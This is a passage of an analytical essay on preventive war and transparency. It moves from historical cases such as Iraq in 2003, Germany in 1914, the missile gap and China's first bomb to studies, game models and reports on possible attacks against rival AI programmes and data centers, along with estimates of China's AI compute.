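*Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (Lake 2010) had already criticised explanations of this kind. The political scientist David Lake accepts that Iraq had a real commitment problem, but argues that bargaining theory cannot explain why the two governments failed to solve it. He points to the administration's prior belief that Saddam was uniquely evil, and to Saddam's inability to send accurate signals to several audiences at once. He does not think private information was an important obstacle, because each government had deluded itself. He also faults the theory for leaving out domestic interest groups and the cost of governing Iraq after the war. Lake therefore calls for a new behavioural theory of war, though *Paradigm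 Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025) still describes war as a bargaining failure.

Lake responded to Debs and Monteiro's account by asking where the uncertainty had been, since nearly everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. In a second post, *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) answered that officials were not certain Iraq was arming but could not rule it out. They accept that the administration misperceived the situation and demanded an exceptionally high standard of proof, but argue that war could have happened without these errors, because a rational government with the same fears could have made the same choice. They also reject Lake's division between the two kinds of problem. In their view, Iraq's inability to promise not to arm could lead to war only because the United States might fail to detect the arming.

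This answer shows that a rational government could have attacked, but not that this one attacked for rational reasons. Whether attacking was rational depends heavily on the war's expected cost, which the White House budget director, Mitch Daniels, put at $50 billion to $60 billion in December 2002. By 2014 the Congressional Research Service had counted about $815 billion. If war costs 14 times as much as expected, a government that would have attacked on a suspicion of 1% should wait until its suspicion reaches 14%. The misjudgement Lake describes may therefore have led to the attack even if the model's logic is right. A critic in Washington Monthly also wrote that the theory does not clearly explain the occupation, which was part of the plan from the start.

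Iraqi records have weakened a different part of Lake's argument. After his capture, Saddam told his FBI interrogator that he had feared an Iranian invasion. American officials concluded that he had kept others unsure about his weapons to deter Iran, a possibility Debs and Monteiro also mention. But Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, reports that scholars have found no sign of such a strategy in millions of pages of the regime's files. Saddam told his colleagues "We have nothing; not even one screw" in a closed meeting in the late 1990s.

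Iraq hid weapons from inspectors after the Gulf War, which made its later honesty hard to believe. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes how Iraq's leaders expected sanctions to continue whether they revealed more or kept denying. Inspectors and American analysts took each new admission as proof of past lying and pressed harder. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) finds that Iraqi leaders tried to admit only what they thought their opponents already knew.

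Even Iraq's efforts to comply could look like guilt. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell cited, as evidence of concealment, intercepted messages in which senior Iraqis ordered officials to clean a site before inspectors arrived. According to Helfont, the full records show that the Iraqis feared residue from a long-defunct programme would cause a false alarm.

All of this assumes the United States invaded Iraq over weapons, and some historians doubt it. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, contrasts a "security school", in which he places Debs, with a "hegemony school" that treats the weapons mainly as a pretext. Ahsan Butt, for example, argues that the United States wanted to demonstrate its power after 11 September and chose Iraq partly because it was weak. If Butt is right, proof that Iraq had disarmed might not have prevented the war. Scholars have seen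 only a fraction of the American documents, so this dispute is unlikely to end soon.

### Germany in 1914

Russia made little secret of its rearmament before the First World War. Its "Great Programme", which became law in the summer of 1914, would enlarge the peacetime army by about 40% by 1917. French loans would pay for railways to carry Russian troops to the German border faster. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia had finished mobilising, so these railways threatened its plan for a war on two fronts.

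Russia even advertised its progress. In June 1914 a St Petersburg newspaper published an article, inspired by the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, which declared that Russia was ready and France must be ready too. It reported that the army's yearly intake of recruits had risen from 450,000 to 580,000. The article was probably meant to encourage France to keep its long period of military service. But Kaiser Wilhelm II also read it, and wrote in the margin that the Russians had finally shown their cards.

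German leaders used the completion date as an argument for acting soon. That spring Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told Jagow that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Jagow repeated the point in his letter of 18 July, where he predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and wrote that Russia would be able to crush Germany in a few years. Bethmann Hollweg admitted in 1918 that the war had been preventive "in a sense".

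The models of visible power shifts fit this evidence best, since German leaders did not need better information about Russia's plans.

In Debs and Monteiro's model, however, the threat of a German attack should have stopped a programme that Germany could see. Russia may have continued partly because it expected its alliance with France to deter Germany. Giving up the programme would also have been dangerous, because Germany had passed a very large increase of its own army in 1913. And Germany could not have destroyed barracks and railways across western Russia without starting a continental war. The model includes only one target and one deterrer, so it leaves out most of these factors.

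Some historians doubt that the preventive motive was decisive, and the documents give them good reason to. Jagow wrote down his conversation with Moltke only after the war, and by his own account he refused to provoke a war. In his July letter he also wrote that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany should not shrink from a fight if one came. Moltke had called for war "the sooner the better" at a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, but Germany stayed at peace. Fritz Fischer's *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) puts more weight on German ambitions for world power than on fear. Marc Trachtenberg's *History and Strategy* (1991) emphasises that Bethmann Hollweg pressed Austria-Hungary to accept a compromise on the night of 29–30 July, which is hard to reconcile with a determination to fight before 1917.

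It seems most likely that German leaders were willing to risk a European war that summer because they expected a later war to go worse, but did not set out to start one. If so, what they knew about Russia's schedule made them less careful in a crisis that had begun for other reasons.

### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite on a similar rocket in October. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies could not check this, and in 1958 they estimated that the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles within about three years of deploying its first.

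President Eisenhower had reason to doubt the boasts. American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 without finding deployed missiles of this kind, but they had photographed only part of the country. He could not explain his doubts in public without revealing the flights. Soviet air defences shot down a U-2 in May 1960, and the overflights stopped.

In August 1960 the United States recovered its first film from a Corona reconnaissance satellite. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Over the next year analysts searched the likely sites and found very few missiles. In September 1961 they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was probably still too high. Information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, also suggested that the Soviets had few missiles.

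Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that revealing weapons makes rivals safer. The fear rested on a factual error about existing weapons, and photographs corrected it within about a year. The photographs came from equipment that the American government controlled, unlike the inspectors' reports on Iraq, so officials had little reason to suspect a trick.

But the United States had not been close to launching a preventive war over the missile gap, so the photographs removed a fear without clearly averting an attack. They may have made an attack easier to imagine. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, a White House aide, Carl Kaysen, studied a surprise strike on the small Soviet long-range force. The study was plausible only because officials now knew how few targets there were and where most of them were. President Kennedy questioned his commanders about such a strike but did not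 order one, and even a few surviving Soviet weapons could have killed millions of Americans.

The American build-up also continued after the missile gap ended. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap, and early in 1961 he sped up missile programmes that had begun under Eisenhower. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The Soviet Union had gained from being overestimated, like the weak rival in the models of misjudged strength. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States could answer a Soviet surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in it. Khrushchev could then no longer use supposed Soviet superiority to bargain over Berlin. But he had withdrawn his deadline for a Berlin settlement four days earlier, so the speech cannot have caused him to do that.

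In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to put medium-range missiles in Cuba. In his memoirs he gives the defence of Cuba as his main reason, but adds that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power. Historians disagree about which motive mattered more. If the balance of power was an important motive, exposing Soviet weakness helped to cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Afterwards the Soviet Union built the large missile force that Khrushchev had pretended to have, and it matched the American number by about the end of the decade.

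The photographs therefore seem to have made American decisions better informed while giving the Soviet Union a stronger reason to arm. Soviet leaders had rejected Eisenhower's open skies proposal in 1955, but the satellites photographed their territory without their consent.

### China's bomb, 1961 to 1964

American officials knew China's first nuclear test was coming well before it happened. Satellites photographed the main sites, and from 1962 pilots from Taiwan flew U-2 aircraft over them. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the American debate from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

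In 1963 the Kennedy administration considered options against China's nuclear programme that ranged from diplomatic pressure to air strikes. That July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

The case against a strike became stronger the following year. Robert Johnson of the State Department's policy planning staff argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia very much, because the United States could still destroy China in a nuclear war. A strike would delay the programme by a few years at best, might miss undiscovered facilities, and could lead China to retaliate elsewhere. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They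 left open a strike on the facilities if fighting with China broke out for another reason. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

Debs and Monteiro's model explains this outcome without assuming that detection failed. Observation could not deter China because American officials judged that a Chinese bomb would do less harm than a war to prevent it. Debs and Monteiro make much the same argument about North Korea.

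China was also harder to deter than the simplest version of the model implies. Its leaders decided in 1955 to build a bomb, partly in response to American nuclear threats. By the 1960s they had already paid for most of the programme, so stopping would have saved only the remaining cost. According to Chinese accounts, Mao Zedong and his colleagues knew in September 1964 that the United States might attack, considered postponing the test, and decided to go ahead.

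The model is less useful for explaining why American views changed. Kennedy had worried far more than Johnson's advisers did about what a Chinese bomb would do, although both administrations were watching the same programme. The drawbacks of attacking had also changed, since by September 1964 the war in Vietnam was growing and a presidential election was less than two months away. An outsider with only the satellite imagery would have had trouble predicting the decision.

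American intelligence was also less complete than it seemed. In August 1964 analysts could see that the test site was nearly ready, but they thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year. They expected China to use plutonium and doubted that it had enough. The bomb instead used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that they had photographed but misjudged. If the administration had been planning to strike at the last moment, this mistake could have led it to act too late.

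### Comparing the cases

Openness about a chosen arms build-up neither guarantees peace nor makes war certain. Russia armed openly and Germany still went to war, while China armed openly and was not attacked.

These cases cannot show how often each outcome occurs, because they are famous examples chosen for their differences. Other cases could easily leave a different impression. In June 2025, for example, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under international inspection.

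It is also hard to separate the effect of visibility from that of other factors. The United States could see more of China's programme in 1964 than of Iraq's supposed one in 2003, and it attacked only Iraq. But it expected much smaller losses from a war with Iraq, which could explain the difference even if visibility had no effect. A better comparison would involve two targets with similar expected losses from an attack, only one of which was hidden.

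Changes within a single rivalry are more informative, because more of the background stays the same. Between 1960 and 1961, satellites gave the United States a much better view of Soviet missiles, and it quickly lowered its estimates of how many there were. Inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 also gave it a better view of Iraq, but it invaded anyway. American officials trusted their own photographs more than inspectors whom Iraq had deceived before. Soviet missiles were also easier to assess, because analysts could count launchers at known kinds of site, while no inspector could prove that Iraq would never resume its weapons programmes.

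## Studies and simulations of preventive attack in a race for advanced AI

No government seems to have attacked another to stop it from developing advanced AI, so analysts have no cases to study and have had to reason about what governments might do. Since 2025 they have listed the conditions that favour an attack, built simple games and commissioned essays from experts, mostly with the United States and China in mind. These methods can show what an attack would depend on, but not how likely one is.

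### Preventing a monopoly and keeping one

In the working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash of RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states to go to war. They later revised the paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Their framework, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

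A rough calculation shows how these factors combine. Suppose leaders think there is a 50% chance that a rival's AGI would shift power decisively, a 40% chance that the rival would then use its power to ruin them, and a 30% chance that an attack would prevent this. An attack would have only a 6% chance of averting disaster, so it would make sense only if the disaster were at least about 17 times as bad as the harm from the attack itself. If the attack were 90% likely to work, the disaster would still have to be more than five times as bad. Few disasters are that much worse than a war with a nuclear-armed rival, which fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

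They analysed three scenarios and found that a state seems more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. When a rival is about to catch up, the leader is still stronger but its relative power is declining, which gives it a reason to attack early. In the model of visible power shifts, suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning a war now but only a 30% chance once its rival also has AGI. With the same discount factor of 0.9 and costs of 0.1 per period, fighting now is worth 7 to the leader and waiting is worth at most 4.6, so it attacks. It would keep the peace if war cost each side more than about 0.23 per period.

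A state trying to prevent a monopoly could face a shift of the same size, so size alone does not explain the finding. Part of the explanation may be that a state with AGI has seen what the technology can do, while a state without it has to act on a forecast. AGI might also make the leader's attack more effective. Still, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it.

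The study's working paper describes its subject as "preventive war risks", while the final version refers to pressures for "preventive military action", a broader category. A cyberattack or a strike on one data center might not start a war, so a low probability of war does not mean sabotage is equally unlikely.

According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting gains for whoever gets there first. In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a trap in this for people who advise governments. Most of them would say that policymakers should understand what powerful AI could do, but Clark points out that policymakers who believe AI could be that powerful may be more willing to attack. A compute declaration could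 have a similar effect if it persuaded a rival that AGI was close.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, introduced the idea of mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The three argue that if any state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They hope this will deter such bids, since a state that expects sabotage has little reason to make one.

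They compare MAIM to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under mutual assured destruction, a state with well-protected weapons can wait until its rival has attacked, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be too late. MAIM is therefore a threat of preventive attack, and it depends on the same conditions as the threat in Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden investment.

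In that model, the threat works only if the chance of detecting a project, multiplied by the chance of stopping it, is at least 1 − k/E, where k is the cost of the project and E is what success would be worth. Suppose a rival has a 90% chance of detecting a bid for superintelligence and an 80% chance of stopping it once detected. The combined chance is 72%, so the threat deters the bid only if the project costs at least 28% of what success is worth. Leaders who expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance may see the project's cost as tiny by comparison. MAIM would work better if sabotage also did much other damage, because those behind a failed bid would then lose more than their investment.

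The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has restated the argument in a form that is easier to test. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks it into three claims, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops ASI and no other country has anything similar.
2. If so, China will act against the American project to avoid this.
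3. If China does so, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war.

The conclusion is that the United States will not develop ASI on its own. Even if each claim were 80% likely given the ones before it, there would be only about a 50% chance that all three were true. The third claim would fail in a particularly dangerous way if China attacked and the United States refused to back down.

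None of the claims covers how China would know when to act. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. AGI may not arrive at a definite moment. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warns in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable.

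A state that cannot tell when a rival's programme has reached the point that would trigger an attack may act too early or too late. In Bas and Coe's model of a nuclear programme, a deterrer that gets no news eventually attacks on suspicion, often when the programme is still at an early stage. The problem may be worse with AI, because the developers themselves might not know how close they are to superintelligence. A government could instead react to something visible, such as an extremely large data center, but it might then attack projects that would never have produced superintelligence.

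It is also unclear whether sabotage would work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme, and they cite analysts on different sides of this question. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary they cite, evaluates the MAIM proposal and its policy implications.

### Restraint and resilience

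Mazarr has also proposed an alternative to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The paper calls MAIM compelling but starts from a very different view of the dangers. It would replace threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

Restraint is subject to the commitment problem, because a state that promises not to seek dominance may break that promise after a breakthrough. As with limits on other sources of power, restraint is more credible if the rival can check it and if it would take a long time to reverse. Slowing a visible construction project might meet both conditions better than a promise about how the state will use a finished system.

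Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself might help states monitor arms control agreements and make binding commitments. This could be valuable later, but it would not help while rivals fear that one of them is about to get AGI first.

Resilience depends less on trust. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. They recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities.

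In the model of hidden investment, such preparations would reduce E, which is also what the deterrer loses if its rival succeeds. In the two-period example, E was 0.4 and an attack cost 0.2. If countermeasures cut E to 0.15, the deterrer would not attack even if it could see everything. The rival would still build the system if it cost less than 0.15, so resilience could prevent an attack without stopping the race. Resilience would also make transparency less important, since a government that can tolerate its rival's success has less need to know how close the rival is to succeeding.

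But the two policies can conflict. A state might see its rival's preparations to withstand an AI-enabled attack as preparations to launch one, particularly if the same AI tools find weaknesses in both sides' computer systems.

### Long ambiguity or a fast race

The RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues contains two nearly opposite accounts of when the danger is greatest. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that it comes from a long period before AGI in which states are deeply unsure of what their rivals can do and intend. A faster and more transparent race could make the world more stable by giving everyone similar expectations. She also thinks AGI itself could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings.

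Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the speed of AI development is itself the danger, because companies and countries that compete fiercely cut corners on safety and security. The consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. He forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027, and that it will make it much easier to wage cyber warfare and develop biological weapons.

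Both could be partly right. If a ten-year period of ambiguity carried a 2% risk of war each year, the total risk would be about 18%. A three-year race would be safer only if its yearly risk stayed below about 6.5%. Kreps's argument therefore depends on how much more dangerous each year of a fast race would be.

The models of visible power shifts suggest that a faster shift is more dangerous. In the earlier example, a rise of 0.5 in a state's chance of winning led to war if it took five steps but not if it took ten, because the slower rise left more time to adjust the bargain. Uncertainty can also keep the peace, as in *Peaceful Uncertainty*. If governments were underestimating what their rivals' AI could do, greater clarity might lead to the attack that Kreps wants to avoid.

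The editors of the collection add that competition may make states less transparent, even after AGI arrives. If so, governments may face a fast and secret race instead of the fast and open one that Kreps describes. Such a race would combine the problems that she and Brundage identify.

### Would AGI defeat nuclear weapons?

How much a rival has to fear depends on whether AGI could overcome its nuclear weapons. In the same collection, Fearon argues that it could not. An attacker would need either a "splendid first strike", which destroys practically all of its opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be used, or a near-perfect defence against the ones that survive. Both are very complex, and nobody could test them under real conditions. The defender can use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons.

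Even a very reliable first strike may leave the target with some nuclear weapons. Suppose a state has 200 nuclear weapons and an AI-assisted strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the strike has only about a 13% chance of destroying all 200. Even at 99.9% per weapon, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives. These odds would not apply if a single cyberattack could disable every weapon at once, which is why disconnecting command systems from outside networks matters so much.

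Fearon concludes that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer. In the models, this means that nuclear weapons limit how far power can shift. This weakens the case for preventive war between the United States and China, but weakens it less when a country has neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable nuclear ally. The motive for war in Fearon's 1995 model, the fear of having to accept worse peace terms later, also remains, because an AGI-powered rival might still demand major concessions over trade or disputed territory.

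He is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction or undermine the social cohesion of whole countries. A preventive attack on a rival state's data centers would do little to prevent this once the technology had spread.

Karl Mueller of RAND points out that peace depends on what leaders believe AGI can do. A government might attack because it fears that its rival will soon be able to disarm it, even if AGI could not make this possible. Brundage similarly warns that such a government may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first".

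The difficulty of testing a first strike supports Fearon's argument but also makes this fear harder to remove. Doubt about whether an untested strike will work should discourage an attacker, but it also leaves the defender unsure that the strike will fail. A cautious attacker and a fearful defender could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on AGI development into three strategies. A state can make an attack less likely to succeed, for example by hardening or hiding its facilities. It can threaten to retaliate, although this is difficult if the attack is an untraceable cyberattack or assassination. Or it can reassure its rival through transparency or shared technology. The first and third strategies can conflict over disclosure, because a state cannot easily hide a facility and also use it to reassure its rival.

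### Reasons to doubt preventive war, and exceptions

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues name three dangers: a rival may win the race, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of AI altogether. They give several reasons to doubt that a state would launch a preventive war. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Eliminating a rival's AI programme may not be feasible. And the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

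The first reason may not last. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Both suggest that American leaders take advanced AI seriously as a source of power, though neither is evidence that they expect superintelligence.

Rendall and colleagues also describe conditions under which the other two reasons might not hold. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. This would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly helps build a more capable one. In that case, better information makes an attack more likely, because a government that might wait if it only suspected an intelligence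 explosion may feel it has to act at once if it has proof.

Taiwan could connect the AI race to an existing dispute. The island supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States. An AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. In such a war, a government could damage its rival's AI programme without having decided to start a preventive war.

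Misjudged strength is another possible cause. Because AI is hard to measure, each side may think it has a good chance of winning. A state may also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its computer systems. As in Slantchev's case of strength that works only in secret, the intruder cannot reveal its advantage to deter its opponent, because the opponent would then repair the weakness. A declaration of chips and data centers would not correct either side's mistake.

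### Games of racing and sabotage

RAND has also published formal models of the race. In the simplest, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate by giving less attention to risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI first and gets a larger reward, but AGI from an accelerated programme is riskier.

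The following numbers are illustrative. The first country to develop AGI gets 10 and the other gets 4. If both countries accelerate or neither does, each is equally likely to be first, but a country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of being first. If the winner accelerated, both countries suffer some harm from the riskier AGI. The table shows a country's expected payoff in each case.

| Harm from riskier AGI | Both hold back | It accelerates alone | It holds back alone | Both accelerate |
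|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 8 | 4.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2 |

When the harm is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. Both end up with 6, although they would have had 7 if both had held back. When the harm is 5, each country does best by making the same choice as its rival. It should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 27% likely to hold back too. This matches the main result of Abraham and colleagues. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks, countries tend to accelerate. If the risks are greater, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

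The example shows when it would help a country to see what its rival is doing. If the harm is 5, proof that the rival is holding back is enough to make restraint worthwhile, but if the harm is 1, the same proof only shows the country that it can get ahead. If countries disagree about the harm, sharing evidence about the dangers of AGI could encourage restraint more than sharing lists of chips. But Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information about the benefits and risks and that neither can attack, so their model explains racing better than preventive war.

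*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage and attack. In its first game, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs. Each addition makes competition stronger and the situation less stable.

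Repeated play does not make cooperation easier in Root's models, though it often does in games of this kind because a player who cheats can expect to be punished later. Similarly, patience does not help keep the peace in the models of visible power shifts. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when he adds growing dangers that both countries share, such as misuse of AI or its spread to others, which could give them a common interest in nonproliferation.

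Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Root expects rivals to sabotage each other. But under MAIM the threat of sabotage is supposed to keep the peace, whereas in Root's first game the two countries actually sabotage each other. Which outcome is more realistic depends on whether a country can reliably avoid sabotage by showing restraint, because a country that expects sabotage either way has no reason to hold back.

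### The CNAS report and its headlines

CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. The report assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without judging whether or when it will arrive. It considers four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it, and both have it. It also stresses that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might not be able to.

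TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented the bombing as a proposal by the report's lead author, Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The passages it quotes instead describe a range of options for a state that has fallen behind, from sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", to attacks with missiles and bombs, which "would be the most dangerous". TechRadar also wrote that the report suggests AGI is inevitable, but the report does not claim this.

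In its executive summary, CNAS recommends running an exercise on the circumstances in which Washington might act against a Chinese AGI programme and the means it might use. None of the summary's nine recommendations is to bomb data centers, and this one comes closest. CNAS also recommends talks with China about AI, better tracking of the inputs to AGI and of important performance thresholds, and preparations to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first.

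The headline was misleading but had some basis. At an online event about the report, Stokes said that agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centers. Deciding this in advance could prevent an attack based on weak evidence, like the invasion of Iraq. It could also make an attack easier to carry out once the evidence seemed good enough.

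The recommendation to prepare for theft could have mixed effects. A state that expects to copy its rival's AGI has less reason to attack, because the rival's lead will not last. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. But a leader that expects to lose its secrets soon may be more tempted to use its advantage while it lasts, as a state trying to keep a monopoly might be.

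China's state-run Global Times reacted angrily. Its article *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and described the report as highly inflammatory. It pointed to CNAS's close ties to the American government and argued that extreme ideas might later become official policy. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if countries could label each other's supercomputers, chip plants and power grids a strategic threat, and called for open international cooperation on AI.

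The editorial shows how a discussion of options can look to the country that might be attacked, although it is not a government statement and Chinese officials may judge the danger differently. If Chinese leaders came to think an American strike was likely, they would have more reason to hide their data centers rather than declare them.

### Attacks on data centers in wartime

Data centers have already been hit in a war. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and senior leaders. *Data Center Warfare* (Kollars, 2026) reports that Iran retaliated with missiles and drones across the Middle East, hitting three Amazon Web Services sites, along with other civilian infrastructure and American bases. TechRadar claimed that the strikes had knocked American military capabilities offline, and treated this as evidence that bombing works against AI systems.

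These strikes are weak evidence of whether a state would start a war to stop AGI. Iran was retaliating in a war that had already begun, and temporarily disrupting a cloud service is much easier than ending a rival's AI programme. Fuhrmann found a similar pattern with nuclear facilities, which states have mostly attacked during existing wars.

Kollars expects the very large data center campuses that companies are now building to become high-value targets, and thinks new clusters of data centers could change defence planning, particularly in the Indo-Pacific. An AI programme that depends on a few campuses would be easier to cripple than one spread over many sites. A government already at war over Taiwan might therefore attack its rival's largest data centers, even if it would never have started a war to destroy them.

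## What declared AI compute tells a rival about capability

A government deciding whether it has reason to attack a rival's data center has to judge what the computers there will produce, even though a missile can hit the building whatever they are running. That judgment depends on how many chips the rival has, what the chips are being used for, and what the resulting AI systems can do. A compute declaration could disclose the number of chips without revealing the other two.

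How much a declaration should change a rival's mind depends on how well it also fits an innocent explanation. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a state is making an all-out attempt to build AGI, and the state proves that it owns a million chips. If states making no such attempt are just as likely to own a million chips, the estimate should stay at 30%. If they are only half as likely to, it should rise to 46%. If the rival then learns that most of the chips are being used for a single training run, and this is nine times as likely in an all-out attempt as otherwise, the estimate should rise from 46% to 89%.

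### Counting the chips

The stock of chips grows so fast that any count is soon out of date. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of 500 systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 2.5 times a year. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest single data center has grown faster, by about 3.3 times a year since August 2024. This estimate rests on only ten observations, and plausible errors in them give a range of 2.3 to 5.1. Growth at single sites also comes in steps, and Epoch AI expects the largest data center's capacity to stay roughly level until the second half of 2027 and then return to the trend.

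The record for electrical power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so a rival that tracked only power would underestimate the growth in compute.

Outsiders can already make rough estimates of AI compute from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But in September 2026 Epoch AI's database covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

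ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip that Chinese developers can use. It measured them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

| Source of China's compute | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
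| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese developers use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A Chinese declaration might not resolve the largest uncertainties in this table. Listing the smuggled chips would mean admitting to smuggling, and the government might leave out chips in other countries. The smuggling estimate is fragile, since news of one alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China raised the 2025 figure from 240,000 to 312,000. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese AI models need, also came to about 2.8 million. That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but ChinaTalk would be surprised if the total were accurate to much better than an order of magnitude.

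China already publishes a national total. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the figure for the end of June. One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. Xinhua does not state the precision of these calculations, and an H100 is about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. The total therefore equals about 1.1 million H100s at 8 bits or 2.2 million at 16 bits. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, about 1.8 million, falls between the two, so a rival could not tell from the official figure whether China had more or fewer chips than outsiders thought.

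China's official compute total had reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September, 146% more than a year earlier, according to *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. At that rate, a year-old declaration would cover only about 40% of the current stock.

### What the chips are doing

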